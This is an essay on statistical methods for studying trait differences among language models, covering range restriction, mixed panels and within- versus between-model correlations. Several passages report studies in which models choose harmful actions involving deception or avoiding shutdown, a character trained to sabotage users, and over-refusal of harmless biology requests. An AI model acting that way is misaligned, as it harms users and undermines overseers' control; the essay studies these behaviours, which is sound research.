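If the true correlation between self-rated caution and refusals is .60 and the variance of refusals is 1, self-ratings account for .36 of that variance and the other .64 is scatter. If the SD of the self-ratings shrinks to 40% of its original size, their variance shrinks to 16%, and the variance in refusals they account for shrinks to .36 × .16 = .058. The scatter is still .64, so the total variance of refusals is now .698. Self-ratings account for .058 / .698, or 8%, of it, and the correlation is the square root of that, .29.

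The two costs add up:

| | True SD 1.0 | True SD .4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the self-ratings | .92 | .64 |
| Correlation with refusals, without error in the self-ratings | .60 | .29 |
| Expected observed correlation | .57 | .23 |
| Independent models needed for 80% power | 22 | 147 |

Unlimited runs would reduce the 147 models to 93. To reduce the number much further, the researcher needs models or items whose scores vary more.

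### How post-training changes trait scores

*The Personality Illusion* compared six base models with the assistants built on them. Each model answered a Big Five inventory and a self-regulation questionnaire 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. In these self-reports, the assistants scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism than the base models. Extraversion and conscientiousness did not change reliably. The paper reports that openness rose by about 1.5 SDs, but that number is a coefficient from a regression that predicts whether a model is a base model or an assistant, so it's safer to rely only on the direction.

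The assistants' scores also varied less on five of the six traits, all except agreeableness. The paper reports a reduction of 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation, and elsewhere a reduction of 60–66% in median absolute deviation, another measure of spread.

The comparison was designed to test stability under repeated prompting, so it doesn't prove that post-training makes models alike. A drop in overall variability could be very good or very bad for a panel study, depending on whether it occurs within or between models. Suppose the base models' scores have between-model and within-model variances of .5 each, and post-training halves the total. The reliability of a single run rises from .5 to 1 if the entire reduction is within models, but falls to zero if it is all between models.

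In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small assistants (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to adopt particular characters. They started each character from about ten first-person statements. Another model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts in character, and the researchers trained the assistants to prefer its answers to their own. They then trained each assistant on 12,000 texts it had written in the new character, including reflections on itself and conversations with itself.

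To measure the result, Maiya and colleagues told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and answer a real user's request without revealing which trait it had chosen. They used GLM 4.5 Air to judge which trait the answer expressed. They then used 25,000 such choices to calculate Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, for about 150 traits.

Before the training, Qwen tended to be methodical and formal, Llama colloquial, and Gemma excitable and even anxious. The average rank correlation between two models' trait scores rose from .44 to .87 after all three learned a gentle, loving character. Each model's scores also spread out, which means its preferences for some traits over others became stronger.

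The rise from .44 to .87 describes profiles, so it doesn't tell us whether the models moved closer together on a given trait. If two models' trait scores have the same mean and an SD of σ, and correlate ρ over the traits, the average squared difference between the models is

2σ²(1 − ρ)

This is 1.12σ² at a correlation of .44 and .26σ² at .87. But σ also grew, and if it grew by a factor of more than about 2.1, the models would be further apart after the training than before, even though their profiles had become much more strongly correlated. The calculation is approximate because Maiya and colleagues report rank correlations and describe the increase in σ only as dramatic.

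This experiment probably overstates how much independent developers' assistants converge, because it used the same model to teach all three models and to judge the results. The same method also produced 11 different characters, including a sarcastic one, a timid one and one that sabotages the user, so developers can use similar post-training techniques to make their assistants differ.

Identical post-training doesn't always erase earlier differences. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on data that differed only in what they contained about AI. They asked each version to choose between an acceptable and a harmful action in thousands of scenarios, on subjects such as deception and avoiding shutdown. Before post-training, the version trained on ordinary data chose the harmful action 45% of the time. The rate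 was 51% with added documents about misbehaving AI, 31% with most discussion of AI removed, and 9% with added documents about well-behaved AI. After the same post-training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary version still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, while the version trained with documents about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time.

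### Why correcting for range restriction is doubtful here

Thorndike's formula, which would raise a correlation of .29 among assistants to .60, assumes that subjects were selected by their scores on the predictor, that the relationship is a straight line, and that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere. Under those assumptions, selection removes some subjects without changing the others, just as an applicant who gets a job has the same test score as before.

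Post-training changes the subjects' scores instead. Suppose it moves every model's self-rated caution toward the same value, shrinking every gap between models to .4 of its original size. The models' order and relative spacing stay the same, so if refusals don't change, the correlation between caution and refusals stays at .60, apart from the effect of noise. Applying the formula would wrongly raise it to .88.

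Post-training can also change how traits relate to each other. In *The Personality Illusion*, the regression slope linking conscientiousness to self-regulation was 7.62 among the base models and 12.32 among the assistants. The slope for agreeableness rose from 6.60 to 11.36, and openness and neuroticism were clearly related to self-regulation only among the assistants. Selection on the predictors alone would leave these slopes unchanged. The comparison involves only six pairs of models, but it suggests that the narrower spread came with stronger relationships, the opposite of what we would expect from range restriction.

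In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the order of the models also changed. The version trained on stories of misbehaving AI made the most harmful choices before post-training, but afterwards it made fewer than the ordinary version. Selecting only some subjects can't cause such a reversal, because the remaining subjects keep their order.

The formula also needs S, the SD in the unrestricted population. This population is clear for job applicants, but for assistants it could be all base models, all assistants ever released, or every model that developers could have built. The choice greatly affects the corrected correlation, as the table shows for an observed correlation of .30.

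| Assumed S, relative to the SD in the panel | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | .43 |
| 2.5 times | .62 |
| 4 times | .78 |

Some selection does occur, since developers don't release every version they train and researchers tend to test well-known models. But these choices depend on benchmark results, safety tests and popularity, and only indirectly on the trait. Le and Schmidt point out that selection on such third variables is the norm in research on people, and that the formula for direct selection then usually corrects too little. They examine an alternative, but it also requires the SD in the unrestricted population. It is safer to report the observed correlation with the panel's SD, and to look for ways to increase the spread.

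### The dispute over similar text

The best-known evidence that models have converged concerns their writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) collected 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. It converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measured how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above .8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from .71 to .82. Two Qwen models gave identical answers when asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth.

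Those numbers look extreme because answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only .1 to .2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this is the wrong comparison. Two answers to one request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, even if they express different ideas. They therefore compared pairs of the original models' answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was already .70 to .72, depending on how they identified the ideas, and 20–32% of the pairs exceeded .8.

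Jiang and colleagues found that 61.2% of pairs exceeded .8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for different ideas, so some convergence remains after the stricter comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this. In their newer panel of 15 models, within-model similarity averaged .805, nearly the same as in the original study.

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the most famous example, Jiang and colleagues' report that metaphors about time fell into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In the 43-model set they reanalyzed, 90.2% of the answers used the river, only 3.3% used weaving, and the rest used many other images. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious, describing two prominent regions in a two-dimensional map of the answers and calling the unrelated pairs only a reference for the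 scale.

Both studies find that models favor a few ideas. Neither shows whether people's answers would be more varied, because neither has a usable set of human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

The outcome of this dispute matters less for a trait study than it may seem. A model that keeps giving similar answers probably has low within-model variance, which makes its trait score more reliable. Similar answers from different models are a problem only if the trait shows in those answers. For example, models that all compare time to a river may still differ in how often they refuse a request.

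The origin of the similarity matters to a researcher who plans to add base models to a panel. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) measured the similarity after each stage of post-training in two sizes each of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Most of it was there after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from written examples. Later training on preferences and rewards added little.

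They then fine-tuned a Llama base model on 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors about other topics. For four of the five topics they tested, the model strongly favored one image, such as a river for time, although none of these images appeared in its fine-tuning data. When they added one metaphor that used the favored image, that image rose to 48–92% of the answers. Adding one that used a food instead, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect. Base models also settled on preferred answers when the prompt encouraged them to respond like an assistant.

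Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplifies existing patterns and can't introduce new ones. The second claim is too strong, since the model learned an implausible metaphor about time after five to seven exposures. But if much of the similarity comes from pre-training, base models from different developers will share some of it, and adding them will create less variety than a researcher might hope.

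### Where assistants still differ

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* found large differences between models by making them choose between two desirable values. The researchers took 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, paired them at random, and had models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. A model can't fully do what the user asks and also protect the business from a false promise.

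Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described seven possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favoring it (6), and matched each model's answer to one of them. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

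Models can disagree about individual requests without differing in traits, because the disagreements may be model-by-item interactions that average out. Some preferences were consistent over many requests, which is more relevant to traits. Claude models emphasized ethical responsibility, Gemini emphasized emotional depth, and the OpenAI models and Grok emphasized efficiency. Preferences on other values, such as social equity and business effectiveness, didn't differ as clearly by developer.

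The models also refused in different ways. OpenAI's o3 was the most likely to decline outright, while Claude models usually gave at least some explanation. These differences are consistent with results from Contreras's panel, where human raters and model judges agreed fairly well on which models were more guarded.

The study has limits as evidence about developers. It included only one model each from Google and xAI, so a difference between companies could just be a difference between models. Claude models wrote about two-thirds of the requests, and Claude 4 Opus also did the scoring. The requests were designed to be hard, so the results don't measure how often assistants differ in everyday use. Still, the results are strong evidence that post-training has not removed the differences between assistants.

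Some of the differences may come from software outside the language model. Claude 4 Opus refused far more biology questions than usual, including a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology. The paper attributes this to a constitutional classifier, a separate filter that Anthropic placed around the model. A caution score based on such questions would measure the model and its filter together.

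### Diagnosing a narrow spread

Before calculating any correlation, a researcher can check how much of the answer scale the models' averages cover. One simple measure is the difference between the highest and lowest averages, divided by the length of the scale. In the invented table at the start of this section, the averages for agreeableness run from 4.0 to 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, so they cover 0.6 / 4, or 15%, of it. In Contreras's panel, the figure for deference is 24%.

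A low share is less of a problem if the scores are reliable, so researchers should interpret it alongside the intraclass correlation (ICC) between models. If the ICC is also low, noise may be hiding small differences, and more runs will help. If it is high, the differences between models are small but stable, though they may still come from answering habits.

The floor and ceiling rates are the shares of answers at the lowest and highest options. High rates suggest that the scale is too narrow to show how models differ. For example, if three models always refuse a request for bomb-making instructions, their refusal rates are all 100%, even if they differ widely on less obvious requests. Repeating the same request won't reveal those differences.

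The S-shaped curve from the capability composite shows how much a ceiling effect can shrink the difference between two models' scores. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability σ(θ − b), where σ is the curve, θ is the model's caution, and b is the level of caution at which a model refuses that request half the time. Two models have θ values of −0.5 and 0.5. On a borderline request with b = 0, they refuse 38% and 62% of the time, a gap of 24 percentage points. On a plainly dangerous request with b = −3.9, the same two models refuse 97% and 99% of the time, a gap of only 2 points.

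It's best to calculate these rates for each item and before reversing any answers, because the average on a balanced scale hides a model's tendency to strongly agree with everything.

A wide spread of scores can also be misleading. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) gave a Big Five inventory to eight models, each playing 1,144 characters. No model matched human respondents on both the range of possible profiles covered and the complexity of the answer patterns. In some models, groups of characters differed by more than six SDs, when a difference of two would already be huge for people. The study compared characters within each model, but the same thing could happen across a panel of models. If half the models answered 1 and half answered 5, their answers would span the whole scale but do little more than sort the models into two groups.

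### Creating more spread

When most answers are at the floor or ceiling, researchers can replace the items with trade-off scenarios, in which every answer gives up something of value. Nearly all assistants will agree that honesty and kindness are important, but they may differ when an honest answer would hurt the user. Researchers can test a large set of scenarios on one group of models, keep those that separate the models, and then use them on a different group. Using the same models for both steps would make the differences look larger than they are.

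Forced choice, the paired format that limited faking in the experiment by Okada and colleagues, applies the same idea to questionnaires, because the respondent can't endorse everything desirable. Maiya and colleagues used a behavioral version, in which the judge looks at how the model answers a user instead of relying on how it describes itself.

Forced choice has a statistical drawback, though. Every point one trait gains is a point another loses, so a simple count of choices gives each model the same total. If k traits have equal variances, their average correlation must then be −1/(k − 1). With five traits that is −.25, even if the traits are unrelated. With the 150 traits in Open Character Training it is −.007, which is negligible. The scores also show only how strong a model's traits are relative to each other, so a model that is very cautious and very kind can get the same scores as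 one that is slightly cautious and slightly kind.

A researcher can also add base models or checkpoints (copies that a developer saves during training) to the panel. Some developers of open models release a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, and Tice and colleagues deliberately made four models that differ in their tendency toward harmful choices. But checkpoints of one model are closely related, so four of them add much less to the effective sample size than four unrelated models. A correlation across the models by Tice and colleagues would also be based on induced variance.

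Base models also have trouble taking the tests, and may respond to a questionnaire item by writing another one. Fortier and colleagues left base models out of their comparison of training stages because these models need special prompts to give coherent answers, which would have made the comparison unfair. If a trait study prompts base models and assistants differently, part of the difference between their scores comes from the prompts.

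Greater spread doesn't guarantee a stronger correlation. *The Personality Illusion* also tested 12 assistants on tasks for risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (the tendency to give in to a user's opinion). Within each model, self-reported traits predicted behavior in the direction expected from human research about as often as chance would. Only the largest Qwen model did clearly better. Range restriction could explain part of this, since assistants' self-reports vary little over prompts and runs. But telling models to play an agreeable character sharply raised their self-rated agreeableness, which gave the self-reports plenty of spread, and hardly changed their sycophancy.

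### How a mixed panel can create a correlation

Combining base models and assistants increases the spread of scores, which can be badly misleading. Researchers who study selection call the general effect range enhancement. In a simulation from *Indirect Selection*, two measures correlate .50 in the full population, and each correlates .80 with a third variable. Keeping only the subjects at the two ends of that third variable raises the correlation between the two measures to .74.

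Post-training can play the part of the third variable, and it can produce a correlation from nothing. Suppose two measures, x and y, correlate ρ within each group and have a within-group SD of 1. A share p of the panel are base models, and the assistants' averages are higher by dₓ on one measure and d_y on the other. The correlation over the whole panel is then

r = [ρ + p(1 − p)dₓd_y] / √{[1 + p(1 − p)dₓ²] · [1 + p(1 − p)d_y²]}

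The table uses ρ = 0, so x tells us nothing about y within either group.

| Panel of 25 models | Gap of 1 SD on both | Gap of 2 SDs on both | Gap of 3 SDs on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 base models, 22 assistants | .10 | .30 | .49 |
| 6 base models, 19 assistants | .15 | .42 | .62 |
| 12 base models, 13 assistants | .20 | .50 | .69 |

With six base models and a gap of two SDs, the correlation of .42 would be statistically significant in an ordinary test. It would show only that post-training changes both measures. If x is self-rated agreeableness and y is the share of polite replies, we would expect that, and it doesn't mean that assistants that rate themselves as more agreeable than other assistants also give a larger share of polite replies.

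A mixed panel can also hide a real relationship. If x and y correlate .50 among base models and .50 among assistants, but post-training raises x by two SDs and lowers y by two, the correlation in a panel with equal numbers of each is −.25.

The simplest safeguard is to calculate the correlation separately for base models and assistants, or to subtract each group's average before combining them. Subtracting the averages is enough only if post-training shifts every model by about the same amount, which it may not. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that post-training consistently makes models behave less like people, and that the gap between base models and their assistants is wider in newer models. If the gaps on x and y grow in the same way, the newest assistants will be furthest from the assistant average on both measures, and x and y will correlate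 among assistants because both change with release date.

If a panel contains both versions of each model, a researcher can instead subtract the base model's scores from its assistant's and correlate the changes in x with the changes in y. This removes whatever the two versions have in common, much as Felsenstein's contrasts do for sister species. It tests only whether post-training that changes one measure more also changes the other more. Each pair gives one data point, so the 12 models that *The Personality Illusion* used to compare base models and assistants would give only six.

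## What a correlation across models says about one model

Suppose that, across a panel, models that rate themselves as more cautious also refuse more requests. This correlation is between the models' average self-ratings and their average refusal rates. We can't infer from it whether an instruction that raises one model's self-rating will also raise its refusals, which could even fall.

Hamaker and Grasman (2015), in *To center or not to center?*, give the example of typing. People who type fast on average tend to be experienced and make fewer mistakes, but any one person makes more mistakes when typing faster.

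### Two relations with opposite signs

In the invented example below, three models each answer the same 20 requests three times, with a different system prompt each time. The first prompt discourages warnings, the second doesn't mention them, and the third encourages them.

| Model | Replies with a warning, by prompt | Refusals, by prompt | Average warnings | Average refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
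| A | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 4, 3 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 9, 8, 7 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 5, 6, 7 | 13, 12, 11 | 6 | 12 |

Across the models' averages, each additional warning goes with two more refusals, a correlation of 1. Within each model, each additional warning goes with one fewer refusal, a correlation of −1. The signs differ because model A treats 6 of the requests as risky, B treats 12 and C 18, and every risky request gets either a warning or a refusal. A model that treats more requests as risky gives more of both, but when a prompt makes a model add a warning, it has one fewer risky request left to refuse.

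Psychologists call a relation ergodic if it is the same between people as within one person. According to *Ergodic Subspace Analysis*, the main theoretical reason for a mismatch is that two aspects of performance depend on the same resource. Similarly, warnings and refusals here both depend on the number of risky requests.

*Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* (Mistry, Branigan and colleagues, 2026) lists two conditions for ergodicity. Every individual must follow the same statistical model, and the properties of that model must not change over time. A language model with fixed parameters may meet the second condition better than a person does. But the first condition, read strictly, rules out the stable differences in average scores that a panel study needs. In data from more than 4,000 children and adolescents, Mistry and colleagues found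 that some links between brain activity and reaction time had one sign across individuals and the opposite sign within individuals.

The same reversal has appeared in research on language models. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) compared how similarly a model represents two languages with how well its training in one carries over to the other. For finding names in text, the correlation was −.18 over all 396 combinations of model and language pair, but between .37 and .60 within each of the three models. The model with the highest average similarity also had the worst average performance, which helped reverse the sign in the combined data.

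### A regression for both relations

One regression can estimate both relations. Let xₘᵢ and yₘᵢ be the scores of model m on two measures in run i, and x̄ₘ the model's average on x. Then

yₘᵢ = β₀ + β_W(xₘᵢ − x̄ₘ) + β_B x̄ₘ + εₘᵢ

- β_W answers a question about change within a model: when x is one point above the model's own average, how much higher or lower is y?
- β_B answers a question about differences between models: if one model's average x is one point higher than another's, how much higher or lower do we expect its average y to be?

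In the invented example, β₀ is 0, β_W is −1 and β_B is 2. For model B under the third prompt, the equation gives 2 × 4 − 1 × (5 − 4) = 7 refusals, as in the table.

The method comes from the economist Yair Mundlak. *The Basics of the Mundlak and Chamberlain Projections* (Baltagi and Wansbeek, 2025) describes his 1978 result that two standard estimators, fixed effects and random effects, agree once the subjects' baselines can depend on their averages. Fixed effects give every subject its own baseline, so β_W compares each model only with itself. A model's size, developer and general capability stay the same over its runs, so they can't bias β_W, but they can affect β_B. *Explaining Fixed Effects* (Bell and Jones, 2014) recommends Mundlak's formulation for this kind of omitted-variable bias.

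Some studies enter the raw score xₘᵢ in place of the deviation from the average. The same equation then reads

yₘᵢ = β₀ + β_W xₘᵢ + (β_B − β_W)x̄ₘ + εₘᵢ

and the coefficient on the average is 3 instead of 2. It now compares models at the same raw score. Model A under the third prompt and model B under the first both give 3 warnings, but B's average is two points higher and it refuses six more requests. The gap can be large in real data. In a school example from *Within, Between, and Contextual Effects*, math scores rose by 5.86 points per unit of a school's average socioeconomic status when the regression used deviations, and by 3.68 when it used raw scores.

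A regression that leaves out each model's average mixes the two relations. Over all nine rows of the invented table, it gives a slope of 1.4, which matches neither the slope across the models' averages nor the slope within any single model. Hamaker and Grasman simulated data with a within-person slope of .3 and a between-person slope of 1. The mixed slope ranged from .32 to .49, depending on how much noise there was at each level.

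### Eleven models and four tasks

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues used Mundlak's regression on 11 models from eight developers. They measured four kinds of behavior:

- Risk-taking is the number of cards a model turns over in a game where cards can bring rewards or penalties.
- Sycophancy is how often a model changes its answer to a moral dilemma after seeing a conflicting opinion.
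- Honesty is how well a model's stated confidence fits its answers to factual questions, and how that confidence changes on review.
- Implicit bias is how strongly a model follows stereotypes in a word-association test.

The models also answered a 44-item Big Five inventory and a questionnaire about the specific behavior, which asked, for example, whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. The behavior questionnaire had two versions for each task, each about a different policy, such as relying on independent judgment or deferring when uncertain.

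To vary each model's scores, the researchers combined three system prompts, three temperatures and three random seeds into 27 settings. In the main design, a model answered a questionnaire and then did the task in the same conversation.

The table shows four of the results, with 95% intervals. All scores are standardized. The coefficients are slopes, so they can exceed 1, and a positive coefficient means that behavior goes in the direction that theory or the stated intention would predict.

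| Self-report | Behavior | Within models | Between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | Avoiding risk | −.05 (−.12 to .01) | .63 (.21 to 1.05) |
| Conscientiousness | Honesty | .01 (−.01 to .03) | .68 (−.26 to 1.63) |
| Openness | Low implicit bias | .01 (−.07 to .09) | −.96 (−1.72 to −.20) |
| Intention to follow the sycophancy-task policy | Following it | .53 (.09 to .98) | .16 (−.25 to .57) |

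Models with higher average neuroticism took less risk, but when one model's neuroticism score varied across settings, its risk-taking hardly changed. For sycophancy, a model's behavior did follow its stated intentions from one condition to the next, but the data don't show whether models with stronger intentions on average also behave more consistently with them.

The Big Five scores could have failed within models because they had no room to vary, so Kocielnik and colleagues checked for this. In the main design, none of the Big Five scores were at the floor or ceiling, and the models ranked consistently across settings, with intraclass correlations of .83 to .96. (When the researchers replaced the settings with 30 character descriptions, 48.2% of openness scores reached the ceiling.)

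However, scores can vary within a model without varying repeatably. When a model retook the inventory in a separate conversation with the same settings, the within-model scores from the two conversations correlated only .10 for neuroticism and .01 for openness. Changing the temperature or seed therefore mostly added noise, so we can't infer from the near-zero coefficients what would happen if something really made a model more neurotic. The character descriptions raised the correlation for openness to .61, and openness still predicted behavior weakly at best, which is a more informative null result. For neuroticism, the correlation rose only to .14, so we still don't know how making a model more neurotic would affect its behavior.

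The sycophancy coefficient has a different problem, because the questionnaire itself changed the models' behavior. They almost never gave in to the conflicting opinion after answering questions about independent judgment, but they gave in 43% of the time after questions about deferring when uncertain. When the researchers compared the two versions of the questionnaire under matched settings, larger shifts in intention did not go with larger shifts in behavior (r = −.02). When the questionnaire and task took place in separate conversations, the average within-model correlation fell from .47 to −.07. The original link probably depended on the questionnaire still being in the conversation.

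An average within-model relation may also be wrong for a particular model. In the main design, sycophancy intentions and behavior correlated .95 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and −.40 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from Anthropic. People differ in this way too. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes a study by Fisher and colleagues in which fear and avoidance correlated positively across people, but a few individuals tended to approach a situation more when they were afraid.

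The between-model coefficients are also limited by the small sample of 11 models. With 11 independent models, a correlation must reach about .60 to be significant in an ordinary test, and the true correlation must be about .76 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The panel also includes two models each from Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba, which may not be independent. If the models in each pair had a similarity of .7 on both measures, the effective sample size would be 8.7.

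The neuroticism result was one of eight Big Five coefficients. Its p-value of .003 would survive a correction for eight tests, but p-values from this method are often too small when there are so few models. The only other significant coefficient went against expectations, since models that rated themselves as more open showed more implicit bias. The regression also didn't adjust for capability. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-reports are useful for choosing between models, but that conclusion is too general for these results. Neuroticism may be useful for predicting risk-taking, but someone needs to test that on new models.

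### Many versions of one model

Researchers can create larger differences within a model by altering it more strongly. Hunter and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-9B, its base model, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, the source of the 19-trait factor analysis mentioned earlier.

To create each version, they tried to increase or decrease one trait using a system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, or reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for showing the trait. GPT-5.6-luna then scored every version's answers on every trait.

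The 73 to 89 usable versions of each model then served as the subjects of a factor analysis. The three factors that the analyses had in common accounted for about half the variance:

- The first combined narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy.
- The second set agreeableness and care for the user against punitiveness and spite.
- The third combined honesty and humility, cooperation, and rule-based ethics.

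The congruence of .92 or higher is impressive, but the three replications are not independent. Two of the models are an assistant and its base model, and the researchers used the same examples to alter all three. Hunter and colleagues point out that natural-language examples of one trait usually contain cues about others. If the examples of narcissism also sound reckless, they could link narcissism and risk-taking in every model.

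All the versions in one analysis have the same base model, so differences in size, pre-training or developer can't explain why their traits correlate, as they could in a panel of existing models, where all of these vary at once. But the researchers chose which differences to create. If they had made 40 versions that were both boastful and reckless, and none that were only one or the other, the two traits would correlate strongly however they were related in ordinary models.

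Fine-tuning can also have similar side effects whatever trait it targets. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B tended to refuse fewer harmful requests and show less concern for the user, even when the researchers targeted other traits. Over 24 traits, the average side effect correlated .88 with the difference between the base model and the assistant, which suggests that fine-tuning partly undid the original post-training. Hunter and colleagues subtracted each method's average shift before the factor analysis, but the traits involved would still correlate if some versions moved further toward the base model than others.

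Fine-tuning a model to change one trait can reveal effects that a correlation across models doesn't. Fine-tuning for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by .59 on the study's standardized scale, but fine-tuning for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only .08. A correlation can't show this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions. Fine-tuning for cooperation also lowered agreeableness by .52, although the two traits sound closely related.

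A factor that replicates in behavior may still not correspond to anything distinct inside the network. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 24 traits and looked for six behavioral factors in its internal activity. Only empathy appeared more clearly than chance would predict.

### Matching the design to the claim

| Claim | Most suitable design |
|---|---|
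| A questionnaire helps rank existing models for selection | A panel of existing models |
| A questionnaire predicts how an unseen model will behave | A panel in which some developers are held out for testing |
| Two methods measure the same trait | A panel, together with induced changes |
| A process inside a model produces the behavior | Experiments on that model |

For selection, the reason for a correlation matters less than whether it will hold. If capability makes models both describe themselves as conscientious and finish their tasks, the questionnaire can still identify models that finish tasks. A buyer has no need to adjust for capability, although a benchmark might serve the same purpose better. The useful question is how often the ranking is right. If both scores are roughly normal, the chance that the model with the higher self-report also scores higher on behavior is

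½ + arcsin(r)/π

This is 63% for a correlation of .40 and 80% for a correlation of .80. More than a third of such choices would therefore be wrong if they were based on the correlation of .40 that Contreras found for verbosity, even if that correlation were exact.

Predicting an unseen model is harder because the new model may come from a developer with a different training recipe. Researchers can estimate the error by fitting the prediction on some developers' models and testing it on the others'. Induced versions are more useful for predicting how a new model will respond to training. In the experiment by Hunter and colleagues, the side effects of fine-tuning one model correlated .71 with the side effects of fine-tuning the other two, and .58 with the effects of system prompts on the same model. The .71 is probably inflated because two of the three models are from the Qwen family.

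To claim that two methods measure the same trait, researchers need a panel of models, because trait scores are supposed to distinguish between models. They also need the comparisons with other traits that Campbell and Fiske require, and checks for the effects of capability and of kinship between models. Researchers can further test the claim by changing the trait in a model. If a questionnaire and a task both measure caution, training a model to be more cautious should move both scores. The training examples should resemble neither measure, so that the model can't learn the right answers to each.

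To support a claim about mechanism, researchers have to experiment on the model in question by changing the proposed process, leaving as much else as possible alone, and seeing whether the behavior changes. A panel can help them choose which process to investigate, but no correlation between models' averages can replace the experiment. Results from one model may not carry over even to a related model, as the two Claude models show.

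### When the two designs agree or disagree

The two designs have different weaknesses, so if both give a similar relation, a single flaw is less likely to explain both results. Capability and kinship can't explain why two measures move together in altered versions of one model, and a researcher's choice of prompts or training examples can't explain a correlation between existing models.

Some explanations would still be possible, though. A general habit of choosing high answers could vary both between models and within one model. Models may also have learned from human writing that timid characters avoid risk, and both developers' character training and a researcher's prompts could draw on that stereotype. The two designs would then agree even if no separate mechanism linked timidity to risk in each model.

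The two results can disagree for several reasons. Something that differs between models may have created the correlation in the panel, or the changes within one model may have been too small or too noisy to show a real relation. An instruction may have changed the model's self-reports but not its behavior. Both results can also be correct, as with the warnings and refusals.

The data on neuroticism and risk-taking can't yet distinguish between these explanations. A larger panel of models, with a capability score for each, would test the relation across models. To test it within one model, researchers would need an intervention that repeatably changes the model's neuroticism, and would then have the model play the card game in a new conversation. If its risk-taking didn't change, the panel result could still help people choose a cautious model, but making a model more neurotic would not be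 a promising way to make it more careful.
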